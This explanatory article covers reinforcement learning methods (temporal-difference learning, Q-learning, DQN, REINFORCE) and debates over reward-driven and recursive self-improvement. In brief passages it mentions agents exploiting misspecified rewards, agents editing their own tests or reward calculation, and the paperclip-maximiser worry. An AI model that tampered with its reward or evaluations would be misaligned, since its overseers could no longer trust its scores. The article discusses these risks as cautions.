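# Reinforcement learning as a route to self-improving agents, and its combination with deep learning

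## What is reinforcement learning, and what does it mean for an agent to improve itself?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The system tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that scored well, without being shown the right one. The mathematics goes back to Richard Bellman's work on sequential decisions in the 1950s. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Sutton formalised the field's central method, temporal-difference learning, in 1988, and in 1989 Watkins introduced Q-learning, which estimates the value of individual actions. Deep reinforcement learning combines such methods with large neural networks.

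Because a reinforcement learning agent produces its own experience, many researchers see reinforcement learning as a way for machines to improve beyond what people can teach them. Whether they are right depends partly on what "improve itself" means, and people use the phrase in at least four ways.

### The loop of action and reward

The learner is called the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action; the environment then returns a reward and a new observation. For example, a robot might collect empty drink cans in an office. It observes whether its battery charge is high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to its charger. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat and a person has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. Searching finds more cans than waiting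 but drains the battery, so the best action depends on its effect on later rewards as well as the immediate one.

By convention, anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors, even though they are inside its body, and the calculation of the reward. An agent may know exactly how its reward is calculated, but it must not be able to change the calculation, because the reward defines the task. Designers choose the reward, and they are usually advised to reward the result they want and let the agent work out how to achieve it. A chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when that loses the game.

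A policy is the agent's rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state, where "state" means the situation the agent is in. (Most of the theory assumes that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future, which is called the Markov property. A robot with one camera rarely has that much to go on.) Training changes the policy so as to increase the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

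G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds about 0.39 to the return, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10 instead of infinity. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

### Value, and how to learn it one step at a time

A state can give no immediate reward and still be valuable because of the rewards that follow. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it keeps following its policy. The environment provides rewards, but, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, value is not observed directly. The agent has to estimate it, and much of the field consists of methods for doing so.

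Most of them start from the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and E stands for the average over the actions the policy may choose and over the rewards and next states that may follow. The value of a state is thus the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over these possibilities. The equation for the best possible policy is the same, except that it uses the action with the highest expected result instead of averaging over actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, traces the equation to dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining the solutions to its subproblems, in this case the values of the next states.

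Someone who had every probability in the environment could write down one such equation per state and solve them all. For the can-collecting robot, with its two states, that is easy. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and in most practical problems nobody has the probabilities in the first place. So the agent estimates values from experience. The obvious way is to play each episode to its end, note the return, and average; these are Monte Carlo methods. Temporal-difference learning updates after a single step. It compares the old estimate with a slightly better-informed one:

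δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The difference δ is the temporal-difference error. The agent then moves V(s) a fraction α of the way, where α is the step size.

Suppose an agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward of 0. The current estimates are V(s) = 0.5 and V(s′) = 0.8, the discount factor is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, so the new estimate is V(s) = 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522. The estimate rose without a reward because the discounted estimate of s′, 0.72, was higher than the estimate of s. Over many steps, such updates carry the effect of a reward back to the states that led to it.

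Updating one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. For a table of values, a fixed policy and a suitably shrinking step size, the estimates provably converge to the true values. Bootstrapping can also use scarce data better than plain averaging does. Suppose an agent has seen eight short episodes, without discounting. One starts in state A, moves to state B with reward 0, and ends there with reward 0. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with reward 1 and one with reward 0. B's estimated value is 0.75. Averaging returns gives A a value of 0, since the only visit to A earned nothing. Temporal-difference learning, run over the same episodes until it settles, gives A a value of 0.75, because A led straight to B. If the future after B does not depend on how the agent got there, 0.75 is the better estimate for the next episode.

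To act better, the agent must use its value estimates to change its policy, so that it picks the action with the highest estimated value in each state. If the estimates are exact, the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state, and a policy that this step cannot improve is already optimal. The agent then estimates the values of the new policy and repeats the process. Exact values are not available in large problems, so the guarantee does not hold there, but most algorithms in use still alternate between estimating values and improving the policy.

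### Exploration, and learning from whose actions

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may never find out that another one is better, so agents have to explore. The simplest method is to take the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one occasionally, say one time in ten. Exploring means giving up reward now for information that may increase reward later, and how to balance the two remains an open problem outside simple cases.

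Exploration also raises the question of whether the agent should learn the value of what it actually does, including random moves, or the value of the best policy, which would make no random moves. On-policy methods learn about the policy that produces the data, while off-policy methods learn about one policy from data produced by another.

A small grid world shows the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. The shortest route to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start, and the agent picks its move at random one time in ten. An on-policy method accounts for the random moves and learns a longer path away from the edge. Q-learning, which is off-policy, learns the shortest route, so a random move sometimes sends the agent over the cliff. Q-learning therefore collects less reward during training,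 but the policy it learns is better once the random moves stop.

A large practical advantage of off-policy learning is that the agent can reuse its old experience or learn from records of people or other programs. However, its estimates are noisier, and it often converges more slowly. The data must also include the actions in question at least occasionally, so the agent cannot learn about recharging from a log in which the robot never recharges.

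### Neural networks, and reward compared with labels

A table with one entry per state is impractical when the states are camera images or passages of text, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The input passes through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result. Without that function, many layers could do no more than a single layer. Gradient descent sets the weights by calculating how a slight change in each weight would change some measure of error, then moving all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. After many such steps, the network fits its data and, if training has gone well, also gives sensible outputs for inputs not in the data.

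In supervised learning, the most familiar use of such networks, every training example is labeled with the correct answer, and the error is the difference between the network's output and that label. A reward is less informative because it scores the action the agent took and gives no direct information about the alternatives. It may also come hundreds of steps late, so the training method has to estimate which actions led to it. Methods such as Q-learning and policy gradients turn rewards into a signal that gradient descent can use.

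Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised learning in that its training data change with the agent's policy, while a labelled dataset stays fixed. A chess program that gets stronger reaches positions it could not have reached before, and trains on those. This is a good part of why people connect reinforcement learning with self-improvement.

### Four meanings of self-improvement

In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require that self-improvement run without continuous human supervision and that each round build on the one before. People start the process, and it can use outside help from teacher models, reward models or automatic checkers. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) is stricter about human involvement and assigns level zero, the lowest on its scale, to any system whose lasting changes depend on human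 intervention or labelling.

In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask separately which part of a self-improving system changes and where the feedback comes from. They call the mechanism that proposes, tests and accepts changes the "improver". They exclude a case often taken for self-improvement, in which a language model criticises its draft and writes a better one but nothing reusable changes, such as the network's weights or its stored tools. The draft is better, but the system starts the next task the same as before.

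In the most modest sense, an agent improves itself by practicing a fixed task. The can-collecting robot changes its policy through its own experience and gets better at collecting cans. People supply nearly everything else: the environment, the reward, the learning rule (the procedure that turns experience into policy changes), the design of the network, and the decision to stop training. An agent that plays a game against copies of itself is at the upper end of this category because its opponents get stronger as it improves, though people still set the rules and the reward for winning.

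The agent may also set its own tasks. In Absolute Zero, one of the systems that Liu and colleagues survey, a single language model both proposes reasoning problems and solves them, and a code executor checks the results. People no longer need to write the problems, but they still make important decisions about what counts as a problem, how results are checked, which proposals earn reward, and which learning rule to use. The ability to invent endless programming puzzles does not by itself enable a system to pose questions that running code cannot check.

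The term "recursive self-improvement" begins to fit once the agent improves its own learning rule. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scheme that Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. In its weak form, a system optimises its performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. In the strong form, the system also improves its ability to improve itself, which could in principle create a feedback loop with no known bound. Much of the recent literature blurs this distinction. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) finds that several methods described as recursive revise their tools or skills using a fixed updating procedure.

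*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* proposes a demanding test of whether an agent's improvement procedure has itself improved. The old and new procedures start from the same agent, with the same experience and the same budget, and the new one must produce a better agent on tasks that neither procedure has seen. This comparison is needed because a fixed procedure can also produce better and better agents. Few systems have been compared this way, and the results Liu and colleagues collect are mixed. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, conclude that systems have, in limited settings, improved how they produce later updates, but that nobody has yet shown unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement.

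Even here, people control much of the process. In the robot system, the agent may not change the division into training and test tasks, the rules for accepting a change (including safety conditions), the budget, or the underlying models. This seems methodologically sound, because if an agent could edit its own tests, its scores would be meaningless.

Last, an AI system may help build its successor. This is the oldest version of the idea, which *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces to the mathematician Irving John Good. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This version differs in kind from the other three because the system that does the work is not the one that benefits. A model can write training code for the next model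 without setting its own tasks or changing its own learning rule.

It is also the version in which human involvement is hardest to discount. People choose the research goals, pay for the computing power, judge the new model and decide whether to release it, which is why Salvaggio asks what the "self" is. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its language model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in a report commissioned by Anthropic that the company's models had improved as much on benchmarks in one year as they would have in two at earlier rates. METR attributed about 80% of that acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful for the estimate.

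## Why do researchers expect self-improvement to come from reward?

Researchers give four arguments for expecting self-improvement to come from reward. An imitator can learn only what its teachers know; the data an agent generates can get harder as the agent gets stronger; checking a result is often easier than producing it; and methods that use more computation have tended to outperform others. Researchers use these arguments to support two claims of very different strength, and an objection to one often doesn't apply to the other. The strong claim is that reward is enough in principle, so an agent that maximised reward well enough in a rich enough world would show every ability that people call intelligence. The practical claim is that training from reward is how people will get machines past human level.

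### The limits of imitation

A language model trained to predict human text learns to produce what people would have written. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that this makes models competent at many tasks but probably cannot make them superhuman at the important ones, because existing text doesn't contain new theorems and technologies. (David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Richard Sutton is known for his work on temporal-difference learning.) The essay adds that developers have used up most of the text that could still improve a strong model, or soon will, and that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", though it gives no measurement of the slowdown.

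Researchers argue that a system trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago would explain a physical problem by spirits, while one trained on answers from 300 years ago would use Newton's laws. People arrived at those laws by making hypotheses and running experiments, and better imitation of the earlier answers would not have led to them.

The argument is weaker when a model learns from many people instead of one. A model trained on the writing of thousands of experts can combine knowledge that no single expert has, and if their mistakes are independent, the majority answer may be better than most of their individual answers. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) accept that an agent may generalise beyond a fixed dataset, but they expect the results to be imperfect in complex environments. For example, a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to contain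 the information needed to build a nut harvester. Imitation may well take a model beyond any individual person, but it doesn't give the model a way to find out which of its new ideas are right.

### Data that keep up with the agent

If human text runs out, agents will need another source of data, and Silver and Sutton argue that any fixed procedure for generating it will soon be too easy. An agent that can solve every two-digit multiplication problem learns nothing from a program that prints more of them. In self-play, the difficulty rises automatically because the opponent improves along with the agent. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, learned Go and chess this way. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics, started from about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more.

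Outside games, though, problems do not get harder just because the agent has improved. Someone or something has to supply a mathematics agent with problems near the edge of its ability. Fresh data does not guarantee progress either, because an agent that settles early into a mediocre habit will mostly collect experience of that habit. Silver and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee about how much experience learning will take, and they accept that it is possible to construct environments where learning fails.

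### Answers that are cheaper to check than to find

Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by trying primes in order takes 23 divisions, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. When answers are easier to check than to find, an agent can learn from a checker much less capable than itself. The agent proposes answers, a simple program checks them, and training makes the successful kind more likely. AlphaProof could learn from proofs that no mathematician had read because a formal proving system checked them.

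On this view, human raters are a worse source of reward. Silver and Sutton point out that an expert who scores a plan before anyone has tried it will mark down good strategies the expert does not appreciate, which limits what the agent can discover.

The argument depends, however, on being able to check an agent's results, and many checks are slow. An agent might design a new drug quickly, but testing it would still take a long time. Silver and Sutton suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

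The agent also has to produce a right answer now and then, or there is nothing to reinforce. In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander imagines an environment that prompts an untrained agent for the sum of 1 and 1. The agent types random characters and takes millions of turns to get a sum right by luck. Longer answers are even less likely to come up by chance. With 30 keys, the chance of randomly typing one particular 20-character answer is about 1 in 3.5 × 10²⁹.

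### The Bitter Lesson

The fourth argument is historical. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten everything else "by a large margin". He attributed this to computation getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if the amount available were fixed, so they build in human expertise, which helps for about the length of a project. Then far more computation becomes available, and a general method overtakes theirs. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026) retells Sutton's example of computer chess, where brute-force search on special hardware defeated programs built around chess knowledge.

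In *Richard S. Sutton*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts the record of general methods, namely search and learning, but asks which problems resemble search and learning closely enough for the lesson to hold.

Predicting text is also a general method that exploits computation, so the essay gives no reason to prefer reward to imitation unless the supply of human text grows more slowly than the supply of computation. It probably does, and this gives simulated experience an advantage, since anyone with more computers can run more games. Physical experience has no such advantage, because cheaper computation does not speed up a robot arm or a clinical trial.

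Together, the four arguments make a good case for the practical claim in domains with a fast simulator and a reliable check, such as board games, formal proof and much of programming. In other domains, each argument depends on something that someone still has to build.

### "Reward is enough"

Silver and colleagues state the strong claim most fully in their 2021 paper. They hypothesise that intelligence and all its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". They propose that this single objective can account for abilities to which researchers had usually given separate objectives, such as labelling images correctly for perception, predicting or parsing sentences for language, and finding an equilibrium for social intelligence.

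"Reward is enough" argues that in a rich environment, an agent needs many abilities to earn the most reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would do better if it could understand conversation, which helps it predict mess, and persuade small children to make less. The choice of reward may hardly matter. Even an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, quarry stone, and eventually found a company.

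"Reward is Enough" argues that abilities will appear without anyone rewarding them directly. This goes beyond the trivial point that a designer can always produce a behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for example by rewarding an agent for each grammatical sentence. The paper's evidence is mostly from games. Earlier Go research treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had trouble joining the parts. AlphaZero became good at all of them together, though its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

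The hypothesis does not explain how to build such an agent, so the paper adds a separate conjecture that powerful agents which learn by trial and error will in practice develop general intelligence when placed in complex environments. The hypothesis could be true and the conjecture false if the best policy showed every ability but no feasible learning process could find it. The paper also notes that experience cannot provide knowledge an agent needs before it has had time to learn. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it can learn about lions, so evolution has to supply that knowledge in advance. For a machine, the designer has to supply it.

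TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that its authors repeat it instead of giving specific evidence. The criticism is partly fair, because the claim that a perfect maximiser has whatever abilities its environment requires is close to true by definition. The conjecture about learning is the part that could turn out false, and a handful of games is thin support for it.

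### Can a single number stand for every goal?

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) disputes the assumption that reward is a scalar, or single number. Real agents have several objectives, and adding them up with fixed weights loses some good compromises. Suppose a delivery robot can choose among three routes, which score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 for speed and safety. With weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The balanced route scores highest only if w is both below 0.4 and above 0.6, so no weighting selects it. A designer can solve this by rewarding the lower of the two scores, which is still one number. That solution fails for a strict priority, in which even the smallest gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed. When both quantities vary continuously, no single number can represent such a ranking.

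Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that animals have no single reward. Pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours, and the value the brain assigns to food rises and falls with appetite. These facts also fit a scalar reward that depends on the animal's state, including its appetite.

They also grant that evolution produced all these drives while optimising only reproductive fitness, and that an artificial agent might likewise develop several internal objectives in the service of one reward. But they consider this a roundabout way to build a machine. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adjust almost immediately when priorities change, while one that has seen only the combined reward has little information to help it adjust. This is mainly an objection to the practical claim.

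The critics' objection about safety gets stronger the more truth there is in the hypothesis. An agent that would found a company to collect pebbles closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligent machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips.

A second group of critics asks which tasks a reward can express. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study rewards that depend only on the current step and prove that such rewards cannot express some tasks. In an environment with two states and two actions, a and b, one such task is to use a in one state and b in the other, either way round. If both ways are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in each state, so using a in both states is also optimal, although the task excludes it. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for a similar reason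 if the state records only the agent's position.

Abel and colleagues sampled random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly every condition they tried, they found some tasks that no reward could express. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a finite environment or reports that none exists. The remedy is often simple, as when the state is changed to record the agent's last move so that a designer can penalise changes of direction.

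Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what a goal must be like for a memoryless reward to capture it. Four of their five conditions are the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty. The fifth concerns time: putting the same step t in front of two possible histories must scale the difference in their value by a fixed factor γ(t). Preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there is a reward r and a value u such that

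u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every history h. This has the same form as the Bellman equation, with a discount that can vary from step to step.

Some goals that seem sensible break the conditions. Suppose a firm wants to maximize expected profit while keeping its expected safety margin at zero or above. Plan A has profit 1 and margin 0. Plan B has profit 3 and margin −1, which breaks the constraint, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose a fair coin decides between the chosen plan and a safer plan C, with profit 0 and margin 1. The mixture with A has expected profit 0.5 and the mixture with B has 1.5. Both satisfy the constraint, so the firm now prefers B, and this reversal violates the axiom of independence. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends this work to goals with several objectives, goals that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" goals, which concern what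 the agent could do as well as what it does.

These results limit the "reward hypothesis", Sutton's older idea that rewards can represent all goals. Silver and colleagues distinguish it from their own hypothesis, which says that pursuing one suitable reward would produce intelligence. A squirrel can be clever without being able to represent every possible goal. The theorems therefore do not refute "reward is enough", and they matter more to a designer who needs a reward for a particular task.

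### Can reinforcement learning design its own learners?

In a reply about self-improvement, Alexander argues that people can design reinforcement learning agents, so a machine with general intelligence should be able to do so too. If reward is enough for general intelligence, some environment must teach agents to design other agents. By this Alexander means writing the code of a new learner, not just updating the agent's own behaviour.

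Showing that agents can master one skill after another will not settle the matter. Once an agent has learned chess, a sceptic can ask for an agent that designs chess learners, then for one that designs designers of chess learners, and so on. Alexander proposes an environment in which a parent agent must write a child agent in a set number of keystrokes and receives a reward equal to the child's measured quality. The fixed number of keystrokes stops the parent from writing trivial children for quick rewards. Measuring the child's quality is difficult, however. The best-known candidate measure, Legg and Hutter's "universal intelligence", averages performance over all computable environments, and no program can calculate it exactly.

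Alexander anticipates the reply that evolution already produced general intelligence through reward. He objects that evolution involves no rewards and that fitness is hard to reduce to a number, since it is unclear whether 20 weak children count for more than three strong ones. He also anticipates the reply that reinforcement learning need only help people build general intelligence, and says that a word processor would meet that standard too.

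Alexander's argument exposes a gap in the strong claim but does not refute it, because it does not show that the required environment is impossible. Current systems do not close the gap. Claude, for example, writes most of Anthropic's code, but it learned from human text before it learned from reward, so its success cannot show what reward would achieve alone.

### The era of experience, and what human text supplies

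Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay turns this argument into a research programme with four features. First, agents should learn from long streams of experience instead of short conversations. A health assistant might track someone's sleep and activity for months and learn which advice worked. Second, agents should act and observe through more than dialogue, by running code, operating computers, or controlling laboratory instruments.

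Third, reward should be grounded, meaning it should come from the consequences of actions, such as exam results for a language tutor or measured strength for a new material. People can still supply it. Someone who eats a cake and says it was good gives grounded feedback, whereas an expert who judges only the recipe does not. One proposal would let users steer which signals count. Fourth, agents should plan from experience, using a world model to predict the effects of their actions, and they may find ways of reasoning unlike human thought.

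The paper acknowledges that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that reasoning that departs from human thought may be harder to interpret. It also expresses hope that agents will notice when people are unhappy and adapt, but does not promise perfect alignment.

The most serious practical objection is that human text supplies the knowledge that makes learning from reward feasible, and much of the evidence for this is in Silver and Sutton's essay. They concede that the agents that mastered games never moved beyond simulators with clear rewards to open-ended reality. Training on human data provided the missing breadth and reduced the need for exploration. A model trained on a lot of mathematical text starts with something better than random characters, so some of its attempts pass the check and give it rewards to learn from.

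Silver and Sutton reply that human data also imposes a ceiling. AlphaProof began with human proofs and went on to solve problems beyond them, which suggests that the ceiling is not fixed. Starting from human data doesn't affect the strong claim, because a designer may supply innate knowledge, as evolution did for the gazelle. It matters a great deal for the practical claim, because it suggests that reward works best as a second stage, after imitation.

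### Who is acting on the case

Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. It aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, a European record for a seed round (CFi.CN, *DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室 强化学习冲刺超级智能*, 2026). Adshead's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (2026) describes the company as "anti-LLM" (opposed to relying on large language models) and its intended products as "superlearners".

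In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. In September it announced six new "cofounders", four of them from DeepMind. Constantin (2026) notes in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that none of the six had founded the company. Sutton has also cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. Silver and Sutton, who wrote the 2025 essay, thus both have a commercial stake in it being right.

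## How does a neural network learn from reward?

Gradient descent needs an error that depends on the network's weights in a known way. A reward comes from the environment, so how it depends on the weights is unknown. For example, nobody can calculate how a video game's score depends on one weight in the network playing it.

Researchers can train a neural network from reward in two ways. They can train it to predict returns, by reducing its prediction error, and have the agent take the action with the highest predicted return. Or they can have the network output the probabilities of actions, and raise the probability of actions that turned out well. Most methods in use today do some of both.

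### From tables to networks

Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ states, according to *Reinforcement Learning*, so no computer could store a table of their values. A robot whose joint angles vary continuously has infinitely many states. Unlimited memory would not help much, because the agent updates a table entry only when it visits that exact state, and in a large environment it may never visit the same state twice.

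A network has far fewer weights than there are states, so each weight affects the estimates for many states at once. The temporal-difference update becomes

θ ← θ + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]∇V(s)

where θ stands for all the weights and ∇V(s) lists how much V(s) would change with each of them. The bracket is the same error as before, and the update now spreads the correction over the weights according to their influence. If an agent misses the ball because its paddle is slightly too far left, the update also lowers the estimates for similar positions that the agent has never been in. This is what makes learning feasible in large environments. It also causes mistakes, since two screens can look alike and differ greatly in value.

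A deep network can also learn from pixels whatever features help it predict the return. Before 2013, researchers who trained game-playing agents from images mostly designed the features by hand and let the agent learn a weighted sum of them. For Atari games, some subtracted the background and gave each of the console's 128 colours its own input channel, which often comes close to labelling the objects on the screen.

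Combining neural networks with reinforcement learning is much older. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, recounts how Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon in 1992 with a neural network and temporal-difference learning. Trained on raw board positions, it played about as well as an earlier program that had learned from expert moves. With carefully chosen features and a million games against itself, it was comparable to the best human players. For the next 20 years, researchers tried to repeat this in other domains and often got bad policies, or weights that grew without limit. Most researchers went back to weighted sums of hand-made features.

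### Q-learning with a network

An agent that knows only V(s) cannot choose an action unless it can also predict where each action leads. Q-learning removes the need for that prediction by estimating Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The best possible values satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. To train a network, Q-learning takes one observed step and uses the right-hand side as a target:

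y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

The loss is the average squared distance between the target and the network's output:

L(θ) = E[ (y − Q(s, a; θ))² ]

Here θ is the current set of weights and θ⁻ is an earlier set. If the step ends the game, there is no next state, so the target is just r.

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the highest estimate in the next state is 5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the network's output for the chosen action was 5.5, the error is 0.45, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise that output.

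This is like supervised learning with y as the label, except that y comes partly from the network itself, so the labels change during training and may be badly wrong at the start. The formula for y does not include the policy that produced the step, which is why Q-learning can be off-policy.

### The deep Q-network

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind, 2013) trained a network in this way on seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), beat earlier learning methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) extended the test to 49 games with a larger network and a more stable training method.

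The 2015 network received the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale. It needed several frames because a single one does not show which way a ball is moving. Three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, fed a layer of 512 units and then one output for each joystick action, of which there were between 4 and 18 depending on the game. A single pass through the network estimated the value of every action. The network had about 1.7 million weights.

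The console drew some objects only on odd or even frames, so the 2015 program combined each frame with the one before. The agent chose an action only on every fourth frame and repeated it in between to save computation. In 2013 this made the lasers in Space Invaders invisible because they blinked at the same rate, so the team switched to every third frame for that game.

At first the agent made all its moves at random, and the share of random moves fell to 10% over the first million frames. During training, every positive reward counted as 1 and every negative reward as −1. This allowed the same settings to work across games with very different scores, but it also meant the agent couldn't distinguish large rewards from small ones.

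Two additions made this training stable enough to work. The first was **experience replay**, an old technique in which the agent stores each step (the state, action, reward and next state) in a memory. The memory holds the latest million frames, and each update uses 32 steps drawn at random from it. This lets the agent learn from the same step many times. It also makes each batch more varied, since successive frames are nearly identical and a batch of them would contain little more information than one frame.

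Replay also weakens the feedback loop between an agent's behaviour and its training data. If the network currently favours moving left, an agent that learns only from its latest moves trains mostly on what happens on the left of the screen. When the network switches to favouring the right, the training data switch too, and the weights can swing back and forth or settle on a poor policy. With replay, the agent trains on a mix of old and new behaviour, so its data change much more slowly.

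The 2015 paper added a **target network**, a copy of the network that supplies the targets and stays frozen for a fixed number of updates between refreshes. Its weights are the θ⁻ in the formula. Freezing the copy helps because the network generalises between neighbouring frames. Suppose the error is 1 and an update raises Q(s, a) by 0.1. If the same update also raises the values in the next frame by 0.1, the target rises by 0.099 and the error shrinks only to 0.999. With a frozen target, the error shrinks to 0.9. The target still changes when the copy is refreshed, but the network trains towards a fixed target until then.

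Mnih and colleagues tested both additions by switching them off in training runs of 10 million frames. Parr reproduces the scores for five games:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

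Replay mattered more in every game except Seaquest, and the two together did better than either alone in every game. Neither guarantees that training will converge.

In the main experiment, Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network on each game for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. They used the same design and settings for every game, although they had chosen these by an informal search on five of the games. DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 games, its score was more than 75% of the way from that of random play to that of a professional games tester, which was the paper's threshold for human level. The tester had practised each game for about two hours.

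In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, DQN learned to dig a tunnel along one side so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall. This is impressive for an agent that received only pixels and a score, because the benefit of digging the tunnel comes much later. DQN did very badly at Montezuma's Revenge, which requires planning over much longer periods. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020, with an agent that added a "meta-controller" to manage learning in the different games.

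### Learning a policy directly

DQN chooses an action by comparing its outputs for all the available actions. That is easy with 18 joystick moves, but a robot with 20 joints and only three settings per joint has about 3.5 billion possible actions, and real motors have a continuous range of settings.

Alternatively, the network can output the policy itself. For a few discrete actions, the network produces one number per action, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a motor, the network can output the centre of a bell curve from which the agent draws the force to apply. According to lecture notes by Kang, in some problems a good policy is simpler than the value function and so quicker to learn. For example, a driver can know when to brake without estimating how the rest of the journey will go.

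What remains is to find out how the weights affect the expected return. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave a family of methods for this under the name REINFORCE. In modern notation, let τ be one complete episode, P(τ) its probability under the current policy, and R(τ) its return. The expected return is

J(θ) = Σ P(τ)R(τ)

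with the sum running over all possible episodes. Changing the weights changes the probabilities, so the gradient is Σ ∇P(τ)R(τ). The agent cannot calculate this sum, because it would have to go through every episode that could possibly happen. But the derivative of ln P is ∇P/P, so P∇ln P can replace ∇P:

∇J = Σ P(τ)∇ln P(τ)R(τ) = E[ R(τ)∇ln P(τ) ]

This is an average over episodes that the policy produces, and the agent can estimate it by playing some.

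It still seems to require P(τ), which depends on how the environment behaves. That probability is a product: the chance of the starting state, the chance that the policy picks each action, and the chance that the environment responds with each next state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms in the sum depend on the weights. The rest have a gradient of zero and disappear:

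∇J = E[ R(τ) Σ ∇ln π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy assigns to the action taken at step t. The University of Washington's *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* stresses that the agent therefore doesn't need to know or control the environment's dynamics. The agent differentiates only its own network. The reward can be any number, including a 1 or 0 from a program that checks an answer.

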